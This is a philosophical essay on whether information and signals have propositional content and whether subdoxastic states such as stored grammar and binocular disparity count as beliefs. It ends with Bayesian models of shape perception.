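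Their objection favours neither side, but Lundgren has cases that favour the critics. In one, two witnesses contradict each other in court. If information must be true, the jurors cannot tell which testimony is information until they decide which is true. It seems more natural to say that they have received two pieces of information and have to decide which to believe. Similarly, people treat tomorrow's weather forecast as information today, without waiting to see whether it rains. But ordinary usage is not uniform, since people also tend to accept that anyone who gets the information that something is so knows that it is so.

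Floridi's other motive was to avoid Carnap and Bar-Hillel's result that a contradiction carries the most information. His alternative measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, starts from the distance Θ between a statement and the situation it describes, which runs from −1 for a contradiction through 0 for perfect accuracy to +1 for a statement true in every case. The degree of informativeness is 1 − Θ², so contradictions and logical truths both score zero. Lundgren replies that one can keep such a measure without requiring truth, by separating what is information from what is informative. A contradiction could then be information without being informative. An example in the encyclopedia independently supports this separation. If exactly 200 guests are coming, the false estimate of 201 is more informative to a caterer than the true estimate of between 100 and 200.

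Lundgren also constructs a paradox out of the sentence "This is not semantic information." If information must be true and the sentence meets the other conditions, then it is information if and only if it is not. This is a weaker argument than the courtroom case, because the liar paradox shows that self-reference causes problems for truth, and any concept defined partly in terms of truth is likely to inherit them. Both sides accept that a testimony or a forecast has a proposition as its content, but they disagree about whether a false one counts as information.

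The question is harder for natural signs. Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish nonnatural information, which often rests on a convention, from natural information, which rests on a reliable correlation. Three rings on a bus's bell carry the nonnatural information that the bus is full, and this information is false if a distracted driver rings three times on an almost empty bus. A ringing doorbell carries natural information about visitors. When children ring the bell and run away, the ring does not carry the information that a visitor is at the door, but it still carries information about there being a visitor, because it makes one much more likely. On this account, natural information entails only the truth of a claim about probability, such as the claim that a visitor is probably there.

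### Signals that exclude nothing

The doorbell is a problem for the argument from possibilities because the ring fits every possibility, including the children. Dretske had already seen this difficulty, in a passage that Chater discusses. Suppose that something is equally likely to be in any of four states, A, B, C and D, and is in B. A signal changes the probabilities to 0.07, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.06. It removes about one of the two bits of uncertainty, so it carries about one bit of information. But we cannot say that it carries the information that the thing is in B, because that would take two bits. The information that the thing is in B or C would take only one bit, but we cannot say that the signal carries that either, because its probability is only 0.87. Dretske's best suggestion was that the signal carries the information that the thing is probably in B. He was not sure that this made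 sense, since "probably in B" is not one of the states the thing can be in.

Chater defends the suggestion with an example involving two dice. The blue die has one spot on five faces and six spots on the other. The red die has six spots on five faces and one spot on the other. A player who sees the thrower pick the blue die cannot tell how it will land, but she learns that the probability of a one is 5/6. Given what she saw, that proposition is certain, so it meets Dretske's condition.

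In the dice example, however, what the player saw ruled out the red die, which the thrower could have picked, and the die's colour fixes the probability. Dretske's example contains no further fact that fixes the probability. Chater deals with Dretske's example by adding a second set of states, one in which B has a probability of 0.80 and one in which it does not. He admits that his theory, which gives propositions no internal structure, treats the connection between "probably B" and "B" as an accident.

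The memo that is wrong once in 100 times raises the same difficulty. Before it arrives, a boss who knows the error rate knows that Herman has lost in 99 out of 100 cases in which the memo reads "Herman". When it arrives, she learns that this memo reads "Herman", which is a proposition about the memo. She can then say that the probability that Herman lost is now 0.99. That proposition is true, but since the draw is over, it describes how strongly her evidence supports a conclusion. Any list of probabilities fixes a proposition that states them, so the information still determines a proposition. It is less clear that this proposition is the content of the memo's information about the draw.

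Skyrms proposed a more direct way of getting from lists to propositions, which Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains with alarm calls. Suppose there are four equally likely states: an eagle, a leopard, a snake or no predator nearby. A call raises the probability of an eagle to 0.6 and of a leopard to 0.4, and rules out the other two states. Skyrms's list for the call is +1.26, +0.68, −∞ and −∞. He takes the call's propositional content to be that one of the states without a −∞ obtains, which here means that there is an eagle or a leopard. On this view, a signal has propositional content only if it rules out some state.

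If a signal excludes nothing, the same recipe gives only the proposition that one of the possible states obtains. For the faulty memo, this is the proposition that one of the eight employees lost, whether the memo reads "Herman" or "Susan". The recipe determines a proposition for every signal, just as every circle has an area whatever its colour. But the proposition is useless for most real signals because, as Birch notes, animal signals almost never reduce the probability of any state to zero.

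Birch's main criticism of the special case is that no signal can have false content. For a signal's content to be false, an animal would have to send the signal in a state that the signal excludes. But Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, so if an animal ever sends the signal in that state, the probability of the state given the signal is above zero, and the signal does not exclude it. For example, vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call on seeing a cheetah, so on Skyrms's account the call never excluded cheetahs. Dretske's account had the same defect, so the extra detail in Skyrms's list doesn't help.

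To allow for error, Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. In evolutionary models of communication, a separating equilibrium is a point at which the mix of strategies in a population stops changing and each state of the world has its own signal. Birch illustrates the proposal with the Philip Sidney game, in which a sender is either needy or healthy and may signal for water, and a donor decides whether to give it.

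Suppose that half the senders are needy, that needy senders always signal, and that healthy ones signal half the time. A signal then raises the probability of need from 1/2 to 2/3. It excludes neither state, so Skyrms's recipe gives it the empty content that the sender is needy or healthy. On Birch's account, if the nearest separating equilibrium is the one at which only needy senders signal, the signal has the content that the sender is needy, so it is false when a healthy sender sends it.

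Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that content and information can differ, but think that the nearest equilibrium sometimes gives the wrong content. One of their examples has three equally probable states and three signals. Senders use signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 they sometimes use signal 2 and sometimes signal 3. Signal 2 therefore occurs only in state 3. But the nearest separating equilibrium can pair signal 2 with state 2, so Birch would have to say that signal 2 means state 2, in which nobody sends it.

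One proposal takes a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. Female fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash when they are ready to mate. Predatory females of the genus *Photuris* copy the flash and eat the males that respond. The male and the *Photinus* female both benefit if he comes, so the flash has the content that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, and it is false when a *Photuris* sends it. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao reach the same result by comparing how much sender and receiver each gain from the signal in each state. Only states in which both gain enter the content. A hungry *Photuris* gains from the flash but the male does not, so her hunger is not part of the content.

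All three proposals assign signals propositions that can be false, and all three derive those propositions partly from something other than the information the signals carry. Suppose that in another species the flash occurred in the same proportions, but males and both kinds of female benefited from every meeting. The flash would change the probabilities of the states exactly as the real one does, but on Skyrms and Barrett's account it would have a different content, that a female of one kind or the other is waiting. So the information a signal carries does not determine these contents, though it does determine the proposition that states the probabilities and the often trivial one that Skyrms's recipe gives.

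Isaac thinks this should not trouble a theorist of information. He calls the demand that content be propositional "essentially vacuous" if it means anything more than that we can evaluate the content. We can evaluate Skyrms's list against the facts. The list for the faulty memo has a positive entry for Herman and a negative one for Susan, so it does well if Herman lost and badly if Susan did. But a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain also does better if it rains than if it stays dry, and we would not call the forecast true in the one case and false in the other. Philosophers who insist on propositions usually want content that is simply true or false, which Isaac's condition does not provide.

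### Amounts, instructions, maps and magnitudes

An amount of information on its own fits none of the stronger claims. In a 1952 experiment that Chater reviews, listeners could reliably identify pure tones only if there were about five or fewer, a limit of about 2.2 bits. The limit was much the same whatever the range and spacing of the frequencies, so we cannot work out from it which tone anyone heard, or even whether the tones were high or low. But it would be odd to treat this as a counterexample to determination, because an amount measures information as kilograms measure a parcel. The 2.2 bits describe an item of information, such as the listener's judgement that she heard the second tone.

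Instructions are a better test. "Shake the thermometer down after use" is useful information for a new nurse, but it is neither true nor false. It fails the opening premise of the argument from possibilities because it concerns what the nurse should do, not how things are. It still divides the possibilities into those in which she obeys and those in which she does not. If a set of possibilities is a proposition, then the instruction determines the proposition that she shakes the thermometer down. But if she didn't, the instruction would not be false, whereas a report or prediction that she did would be. The instruction therefore determines a proposition without being identical to one, and it has that proposition as its content only if commands, as well as beliefs, can have propositions as their contents. The same holds for the "Get off!!" that Gendler attributes to the frightened visitor.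 It determines the proposition that she leaves the walkway, but she need not be in any state that takes this proposition to be true.

Skyrms and Barrett say that many signals carry information about both the state the sender observes and the act the receiver will perform. A vervet's eagle call raises both the probability that an eagle is present and the probability that the other monkeys will take cover. Skyrms and Barrett use "propositional" only for the meaning that concerns the state. But the information about the act also fixes a proposition, that the monkeys will probably take cover, which is either true or false. This proposition is a prediction, so it would not be enough to translate the call as an order.

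Maps can be right or wrong, but they are seldom exactly right. According to Lundgren, this is partly why Floridi requires information to be "truthful" instead of true. Lundgren points out that a flat map of a round earth is strictly false. The coarse-grained conception can deal with this if we allow a margin of error. A map then determines the set of worlds in which the land is laid out as the map shows it, to within the accuracy that its makers intended. But a map that is accurate enough for a hiker may not be accurate enough for a surveyor. Lundgren finds it confusing to say that something could be information in one context but not in another, and prefers to say that the map is information whose usefulness varies.

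Maps fit the structured conception of propositions less well. Elisabeth Camp and Michael Rescorla argue that maps are not built like sentences. A sentence combines a subject with a predicate, whereas a map combines symbols by placing them in space, where the distances between them matter. Rescorla also notes that if a map marks the churches in a county, a blank at some place represents the absence of a church there, but a speaker who says nothing about a place has not denied that it has a church. A very long series of sentences could list everything the map shows, as Dretske remarked of photographs, but there are many such lists and nothing in the map singles one out. Description therefore holds for maps and pictures, and determination holds for coarse-grained propositions but not for structured ones.

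Continuous magnitudes add a further difficulty. Suppose the visitor's visual system registers the canyon's depth by the strength of some response in her brain. The response is not in feet or metres, so it does not favour the structured proposition that the drop is 4,000 feet over the proposition that it is about 1,219 metres. On a coarse-grained view, these are the same proposition. But the response is also imprecise, and becomes less precise as the distance grows. Jacob Beck stresses that animals' ability to discriminate magnitudes such as numbers and durations depends on ratios. An animal may distinguish 40 from 50 but not 49 from 50. Beck concludes that animals' representations of magnitudes do not combine as freely as concepts do, which matters for whether they could be beliefs.

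To determine a proposition about the depth, the visitor's response would have to exclude a definite set of depths. It makes 4,000 feet likely, 3,500 less likely and 400 very unlikely, with no sharp boundary. A theorist could draw one, for instance by excluding every depth with a probability of one in 1,000 or less, but that boundary would be the theorist's and not part of the response. Otherwise we have to treat the response like the faulty memo and say that it determines a proposition about probabilities.

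### Items of information without a truth value

Situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry began in the 1980s and Keith Devlin later developed, separates information from propositions by design. A possible world settles every question there is, but people and animals get information about limited parts of the world. Barwise and Perry therefore took situations as basic, where a situation is a part of reality such as the conditions on the walkway at noon. An item of information, which Devlin calls an infon, consists of a relation, the things that stand in it, and a 1 or a 0 to mark whether they do or do not. For example:

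σ = ⟨⟨raining, the canyon, noon; 1⟩⟩

In situation theory, a situation *s* either supports an infon σ, written *s* ⊨ σ, or does not. The proposition is the claim that *s* supports σ, and this claim, rather than the infon, is true or false. A situation can fail to support an infon without supporting its opposite. The situation inside a windowless kitchen in Seoul, for example, supports neither σ nor the opposite infon, which has a 0 in place of the 1.

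If information consists of infons, then identity is false. Whether determination holds depends on what the infon leaves out. The infon ⟨⟨raining, noon; 1⟩⟩, for example, specifies no place. It may yield a true proposition when paired with the weather in Seoul and a false one when paired with the weather at the canyon, so by itself it does not determine which of these propositions it goes with. Isaac describes this general approach as treating information as a "gappy proposition" that context or background knowledge fills in. Similarly, the thermometer's reading yields a proposition about Ann only together with the fact that she used the thermometer last.

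A defender of determination could close the gap with a rule that every infon determines the proposition that some situation supports it. The content of ⟨⟨raining, noon; 1⟩⟩ would then be that it is raining somewhere at noon, which is almost always true and doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better rule would be that an infon determines the set of all situations that support it. This set resembles a coarse-grained proposition, except that its members are ways that part of the world could be, not ways the whole world could be. But the set is not true or false outright, because the rainy situation in Seoul belongs to it and the dry one at the canyon does not. Anyone who calls it a proposition has to accept that a proposition can be true of one place and false of another at the same time.

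## States that carry information but are not beliefs

Even if the response in the visitor's visual system does determine a proposition about how far down the canyon floor is, it might not be a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that the mind contains many states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. He called them "subdoxastic", from the Greek *doxa*, meaning opinion or belief.

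Philosophers of knowledge had already allowed for such states. Not every belief can rest on other beliefs, or the chain of reasons would run in a circle or never end. On one common view, someone who sees a pig a few metres away comes to believe that there is a pig nearby without inferring it from anything else she believes. Some state in her must still have produced that belief, and Stich asked how such states differ from the beliefs they produce.

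### Grammar, dots and photographs

Stich's first example is grammar. After only a few examples, people with no training in grammar can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and they largely agree with each other, but they cannot explain how they do it. Their judgements presumably depend on states that store information about the rules of their language. Stich suspected that speakers do not store rules in so simple a form, but assumed they do to keep the example clear.

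The vision scientist Béla Julesz filled a grid of 100 × 100 cells with random black and white dots, so that neither eye's picture contained any clue to depth. When each eye saw an identical copy, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted one section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. To produce this effect, the visual system has to register binocular disparity, the difference between the positions of matching dots in the two eyes. Viewers believed that some dots looked nearer than others but could not say why.

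The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, identical except that her pupils had been enlarged in one. The men regularly said that she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't explain why, and most could not find any difference between the pictures. Something in them must have registered the size of the pupils.

### Conscious access and inference

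Stich thought it intuitively obvious that none of these states is a belief, and looked for the features of belief that explain why. One is conscious access. If we ask a cooperative adult about something she believes, she will generally say that it is so. If she is paralysed, or wants to mislead us, the answer will still come to mind. Stich allowed for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by requiring this access only when no psychological mechanism is blocking the usual route to awareness. But he thought we would be reluctant to accept a whole category of beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness, as the states that store grammar and disparity seem to be. Speakers do not recognise the rules of their grammar when a linguist states them, which is one reason grammars are so hard to write.

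The other feature is inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", in Stich's phrase, because almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose that a speaker's language system stores a rule *r*, and that she comes to believe that if *r* is a rule of her language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed, even mistakenly, that *r* is a rule of her language, she would probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But because her language system merely stores *r*, she lacks this second premise and does not draw the conclusion.

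The disparity example shows that the isolation runs in both directions. Suppose a state in the visual system represents a dot on the left retina as lying five seconds of arc nearer the nose than its partner on the right retina. The state can lead directly only to beliefs about how things look, such as that the dot seems closer than its neighbours. A scientist who believed the same thing about the dot could use that belief to check an instrument or win a bet. She could have acquired it in many ways, such as reading a dial or trusting a colleague, but probably no belief could put the visual system into its state by inference.

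Hess's photographs are the hardest case because access doesn't clearly separate the men's state from a belief. If an experimenter asked the men whether the woman's pupils differed between the photographs, some might look and notice that they did. Similarly, a woman asked for her mother's maiden name can give it because she knew it all along, even though she was not thinking about it. Stich replied that the question about the maiden name brings an existing belief to mind, whereas the question about the pupils leads the men to form a new one. He supported this by arguing that a man who has noticed that the earlobes are also larger in the retouched photograph will not infer that several of her features are larger unless he first becomes aware of the pupils.

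The example is less decisive than the one about Chomsky, because people often fail to combine beliefs they are not thinking about. A better test would be to take the photographs away before asking. A man who believed the pupils differed should be able to say so from memory, at least for a while. If he has to look again to answer, it is reasonable to say he is forming the belief for the first time.

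All three examples rely on the idea that a state can represent something that nobody believes. Stich proposed that a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes, its role in inference, or its other effects. The disparity state has some of the causes and a few of the effects that a belief about disparity would have. Resemblance comes in degrees, and Stich set no minimum, so whether a state represents *p* depends partly on the purposes of the person describing it. Stich explains representation in terms of belief, which reverses Dretske's approach of building belief out of information. Anyone who accepts Stich's proposal cannot also use representation to explain what belief is, because the explanation would be circular.

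### Whether perception is inference

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued for a much wider notion of belief in his book *Thought* (1973), and Stich reconstructed the argument in order to reject it:

1. Perceivers arrive at beliefs about their surroundings by inference, and the inference starts from the stimulation of the sense organs.
2. Inference is a relation among beliefs only.
3. So the stimulations, and all the states between them and the final belief, are themselves beliefs.

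Harman argued that perception can involve inference. He pointed out that people judge how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and that these cues make the judgement reasonable. We naturally say that computers infer, so we can say the same of perceivers if we think of them as processing information. He also denied that the inference starts from how things look, because the same cues help to determine how they look.

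Stich thought that Harman was probably right about perception but had given the wrong reason. Whether perception involves inference depends on whether the processes in the visual system are like those by which people reason from one belief to another, not on how natural it sounds to call them "inference", and that is an empirical question. If they are alike, Stich would conclude that inference also relates states that are not beliefs, and so give up the second premise. This is more than a choice of words, because if people stretched "belief" to cover the stimulation of the retina, they would need a new word for the accessible and integrated states that "belief" used to pick out.

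Stich then asked Harman what the perceiver is supposed to believe when light strikes her retina. Harman admitted that most perceivers know nothing about their retinas, so he could not say she believes that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way. He answered that the stimulations are not about the retina but are themselves the data, and that they represent things in a way we cannot easily put into words, though we might if we knew more about the system. "But beliefs that what?" Stich asked. Any sentence we proposed would meet the same difficulty, because the perceiver would have no access to the supposed belief and could do almost nothing with it. If no sentence could express it, then Harman had conceded that these states differ from ordinary beliefs. On Stich's own view, the state can represent something quite ordinary that the perceiver does not believe, so its content is not mysterious.

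Many psychologists have agreed with Harman that perception involves inference. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed it in 1867, and some recent theorists describe the brain as calculating the probable causes of its sensory input. The usual examples concern size. According to Emmert's law, an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of a railway track that recedes into the distance, and the upper bar looks longer. If the track makes the upper bar seem 20 per cent farther away, then by Emmert's law it should look 20 per cent longer, so the visual system seems to have inferred the size from the distance and the angle.

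Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that the visual processing behind illusions such as the Ponzo illusion is literally inference. Someone who believes that a shop is open and sells bread might come to think "it sells bread" because one idea calls up another, which would be association even though the conclusion follows. To infer it, they argue, she has to take what she already believes to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason. A person looking at the Ponzo illusion does nothing like this with Emmert's law, which she has probably never heard of. Any inference would have to be made by a homunculus, a smaller thinker inside her. Ludwig and Munroe argue that the visual system does not meet the conditions for being a thinker. Even if it did, we would still have to explain its abilities. If we could explain them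 without a further homunculus, we could have explained the person's abilities in the same way, without the first homunculus.

The last step of this argument is hasty. An engineer who could describe every transistor in a calculator might still learn something from a description that says one part adds and another stores the total. Ludwig and Munroe accept that talk of unconscious inference helps scientists predict illusions and describe how the visual system is organised. They therefore disagree with Stich largely about how much a process must share with conscious reasoning to count as inference.

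Harman's argument fails on either standard for inference. If inference requires a thinker who takes her premises to support her conclusion, then it may well relate only beliefs and similar attitudes, but the visual system does not infer. If any process with the right overall pattern counts as inference, then the visual system probably does infer, but we no longer have a reason to think that inference relates only beliefs.

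### Tacit knowledge of grammar

Grammar offers a stronger case for unconscious belief than vision does, because speakers understand sentences that are new to them. According to a natural explanation in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, they work out what a new sentence means from what they already believe about words and the ways of combining them. Thomas Nagel added that people sometimes recognise a rule, when they hear it, as one they have always followed. For example, English speakers may well recognise the rule that adjectives of opinion come before those of age, and those of age before those of colour, as in "cute old purple house". Stich objected in 1971 that most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for anyone to recognise in this way. Such recognition is also weak evidence, since the speaker may be forming a new belief about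 an existing habit, much as one of Hess's subjects might form a belief about the pupils once someone asked.

Gareth Evans argued that speakers' tacit knowledge of grammar is not belief, because a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains the argument using a rat that has learned to avoid a food that made it sick. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but we would mean only that it habitually avoids the food. A person with the belief might also keep the food from her children, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. If the rat began putting the food where its rivals and the experimenter would eat it, we would have a reason to credit it with a belief.

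Tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule serves only one project, understanding sentences. We cannot say what desire makes the speaker use it for that purpose, or what she would do with it if she wanted something else. The philosopher John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also serves few projects. Wright replied that knowledge of the plot would explain different behaviour if the person's other beliefs and desires changed. Someone who knows the plot could use it to pass an exam or to spoil the ending for a friend, whereas a stored rule of grammar has no such uses.

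Evans explained tacit knowledge as a disposition rather than a belief. He described a miniature language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences of the form "*a* is *F*". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. The two theories assign the same meanings, but Evans thought that only the shorter one might describe how speakers' understanding is organised. On his account, a speaker who tacitly knows that *a* names John is disposed to judge that "*a* is *F*" is true just in case John is bald, provided she also tacitly knows that *F* applies to bald things. Evans took this disposition to be a real state underlying her judgements, so a single state for *a* would help to explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it.

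This makes the claim testable. If speakers have one state for each name and one for each predicate, they should be able to understand new combinations of words they already know. A speaker who lost her grasp of one name should also lose all ten sentences containing it, and one who lost a name and a predicate should lose 19. If speakers had a separate state for each of the 100 sentences, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

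Wright thought that such evidence would be important but would not show what Evans wanted it to show. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state plays a part in understanding the ten sentences containing *a*. We could then explain the pattern of learning and loss without claiming that the state has a content, such as that *a* names John.

Waights Hickman disputes the view that understanding depends on states below the level of the person, and proposes a "cognitivist" alternative on which speakers have genuine propositional knowledge of meanings and can use it in reasoning, even when they cannot put it into words. By Evans's test, this is more plausible for words than for sentence structure. Someone who knows what "poison" means can use that knowledge to label a bottle, solve a crossword or mislead a foreigner. It is hard to think of a similar use she could make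 of an abstract principle of syntax that she had never heard stated.

### The Generality Constraint

Evans also connected belief with the possession of concepts. If the visitor can think that the glass is thick and that the rail is cold, she can also think that the glass is cold and that the rail is thick. Evans's Generality Constraint makes this a requirement on all thought. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which she has a conception. This is because thinking that *a* is *F* exercises two abilities, one for thinking about *a* and one for thinking about things as *F*, and she can use each of them in other thoughts.

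Evans held that the Generality Constraint applies to thoughts but not to states that merely process information. Martin Davies used this to separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. A child may believe that her birthday is near while her visual system registers that a dot has a disparity of five seconds of arc. She cannot think that anything has that disparity, because she has no concept of disparity, and her visual system holds no information about birthdays. Neither can recombine the elements of the two states. The states of some subsystem might happen to recombine in all the ways Evans required, but Davies held that this would be an accident of its design, whereas someone whose thoughts did not recombine would not be thinking at all.

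According to Skidelsky's *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (2007), Davies also wanted concepts to explain the two features that Stich had found, conscious access and inferential integration. Stich ended his paper by asking why the two go together, and could offer only a hunch that it was no accident. Davies answered that having access to a state's content means having that content available for thought, which requires concepts. A belief can enter into many inferences because its parts can recur in other beliefs, and this also requires concepts.

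The Chomsky example shows that a lack of concepts cannot be what isolates the state that stores *r*. Stich's speaker believes that if *r* is a rule of her language, then Chomsky is mistaken, so she must have the concepts needed to think about *r*. Yet the state that stores *r* still does not combine with her belief. A professional linguist's stored rules are just as isolated as anyone else's. Davies therefore has to say that the state does not use the speaker's concepts, even when she has all the concepts needed to describe it.

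Philosophers also disagree about how strong the Generality Constraint is. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's version and defends a weaker one. A weaker constraint leaves more room for thinkers whose concepts combine only in limited ways, such as animals that, according to Beck, represent numbers and durations but can't combine these representations freely.

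### Whether any criterion draws a clear line

Skidelsky argues that neither access, integration nor concepts marks a principled boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Davies had already criticized the access criterion. If some beliefs are unconscious, being unconscious cannot be enough to make a state subdoxastic. Ordinary reasoning also has unconscious elements, since someone can conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and give those premises as her reasons, without being able to state the general rule she followed. Davies also imagined a subdoxastic state that its subject felt as a twinge, and the twinge would not make it a belief.

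Skidelsky agrees with Davies's conclusion but finds Davies's arguments for it weak. The example about reasoning concerns a process, and a defender of the criterion can restrict it to states. A twinge is an experience, and experiences are not beliefs in any case. Feeling a twinge is also not conscious access in Stich's sense, since it does not reveal what the state represents. The argument from unconscious beliefs is more serious, but Stich's clause about blocking mechanisms was meant to answer it.

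Mark Richard argued against inferential integration as a test for belief. A person who does not know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may believe that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and that Clemens is asleep, without concluding that there will be trouble. Both states are beliefs, so a failure to combine does not show that one of them isn't. Stored rules of grammar may likewise fail to combine with beliefs only because the language system represents them in a different format. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson discusses an example from David Lewis that does not depend on a difference in names. Somebody believes that Nassau Street runs roughly east to west, that the nearby railway runs roughly north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. Lewis suggested that such a person's beliefs are divided into fragments that guide her on different occasions.

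These examples show that integration is never complete, but beliefs are still less isolated than stored rules. If someone tells Richard's subject that Twain is Clemens, she will expect trouble at once. If someone shows Lewis's subject a map, she will give up one of her three beliefs. No such information would help Stich's speaker use the stored rule. She could learn from a linguist that her language system stores *r*, but she would then infer the conclusion about Chomsky from what the linguist told her, not from the stored state.

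Some cases between these extremes are harder to classify. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes a baseball fielder who cannot say where a ball will land but runs to the right place to catch it. The state that guides him responds to what he sees, and it could also serve other projects, such as dodging the ball or missing the catch on purpose. By contrast, states that people can express are often slow to respond to evidence. A student may read a sound proof that there are different sizes of infinity several times before she believes it. Marley-Payne concludes that evidence and inference do not favour the opinions people can state over other states that guide them. That may be right about the fielder, but it doesn't follow for states that carry information about disparity or grammar, which meet these conditions far less well than his does.

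Perceptual experience is a problem for Davies's criterion. People can see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, so some philosophers, including Davies, hold that experience has nonconceptual content. If nonconceptual content were enough to make a state subdoxastic, seeing a particular shade of red would be subdoxastic, which nobody accepts. This does not affect Davies's other claim, that a state is a belief only if its content is conceptual. The problem therefore matters for sorting all mental states into two groups, but not for deciding whether the disparity state is a belief.

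Skidelsky prefers to ask whether a state belongs to the person or is subpersonal. This handles the example of colour, since it is the person who sees the shade of red. But the distinction still relies partly on the old criteria, because to decide whether the fielder's state belongs to him, we would have to ask how it connects with his other beliefs, desires and actions. Skidelsky accepts that the new distinction includes modified versions of the three criteria.

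### No proposition, or one that nobody believes

Even if the disparity state is not a belief, it might still have a proposition as its content. Stich thought it does, since he saw no special problem in saying what such states represent. This is straightforward on the coarse-grained conception, where the state fits only the worlds in which the dot has roughly the disparity that the visual system registers. The state can also be wrong, for instance if the visual system matches a dot in one eye with the wrong dot in the other.

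If propositions are built out of the thinker's concepts, the child's disparity state cannot have a proposition as its content, because she has no concept of disparity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes two ways of understanding how such states differ from beliefs. On the state view, which Richard Heck distinguished in 2000, a belief and a perceptual state can have the same content, but only the belief requires the relevant concepts. On the content view, the two states have different kinds of content. Stalnaker can accept only the state view, because he thinks all contents are sets of possible worlds.

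José Luis Bermúdez objects that the state view does not explain why, if two states have the same content, one should require concepts and the other not. Its defenders can answer that beliefs have a different functional role, but Bermúdez would then ask why that role requires concepts. Josefa Toribio argues that a description of a state's content should be faithful to how the creature grasps the world, so a creature without concepts cannot be in states with conceptual content. This is a good principle for describing what the child sees or thinks, but it has less force for her disparity state, because she does not grasp anything by being in it.

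Drayson points out that vision scientists who explain the child's depth perception attribute content to a subsystem, or to a symbol within it, and not to the child. The requirement that thinkers possess the concepts in their thoughts then does not apply, because nobody is claiming that she has the thought. The proposition about disparity is the content of a state in her, and she bears no attitude to it. Ludwig and Munroe think that "representation" in such explanations is a technical term with little in common with its ordinary sense. If so, calling the content a proposition means only that the state covaries with disparity and that the rest of the visual system uses it accordingly.

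Stored grammar is a more doubtful case. Davies thought that the rules were probably built into the way the language system works rather than represented in it. An example from W. V. Quine, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how little we could learn about this from speech alone. Two schools in Denmark teach English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. All the boys sound alike, and both grammars fit everything they say, but each grammar guides only half of them. Evans's evidence about which sentences a speaker learns or loses together might reveal more of the underlying structure. But if a rule is part of how the system operates, as the rule for concluding *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" may be in ordinary reasoning, a linguist can state it as a proposition about the speaker even though no state of hers has that proposition as its content.

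## Whether the "beliefs" of probabilistic brain models are beliefs

Stich denied that the states by which the visual system registers depth are beliefs, but many neuroscientists now routinely call states of this kind beliefs. In their models, the brain estimates how probable various states of the world are. *A Mathematical Perspective on Neurophenomenology* (2024) refers in passing to "a belief (i.e. a probability distribution)". A probability distribution assigns probabilities, adding up to 1, to a range of possibilities, called the distribution's support. Albarracin and Pitliya (2022), in *The nature of beliefs and believing*, distinguish this sense of "belief" from the older one, in which a belief is an attitude to a proposition.

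The best-known theory to use the word in this way is predictive processing. As Dewhurst (2017) explains it in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, the brain uses an internal model to predict its sensory input, rather than starting with raw input and refining it into a picture of the world. It then corrects the model using the difference between the predicted and actual input, called prediction error. The model has many levels. The lower levels predict details such as edges and gradients of light, and the higher levels predict more stable things, such as a whole cat that is only partly visible as it moves behind an obstacle. The brain can also reduce the error by moving the body until the input matches the prediction, which is called active inference. Active inference is also the name of a broader theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that covers perception, learning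 and decision.

### A bump or a dent

A grey disc that is white at the top and fades to black at the bottom looks like a bump. If we turn the page upside down, it looks like a dent. The picture is ambiguous because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same pattern of light and dark. Vision scientists have long explained what people see by two assumptions in the visual system, that a single light illuminates the whole scene and that it shines from above (*Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination*).

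A Bayesian model treats this as a calculation of probabilities. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each shape before the image arrives. The likelihood is the probability of getting this image if the disc has a given shape. Bayes' theorem combines them into a posterior, the probability of each shape given the image:

*P*(convex | image) = *P*(image | convex) × *P*(convex) / *P*(image)

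Suppose the prior is 0.6 for convex and 0.4 for concave, and the system gives a probability of 0.9 to light from above and 0.1 to light from below. A disc that is bright at the top must be lit from above if it is convex and from below if it is concave, so the likelihood is 0.9 for convex and 0.1 for concave.

| Shape | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
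| Concave | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

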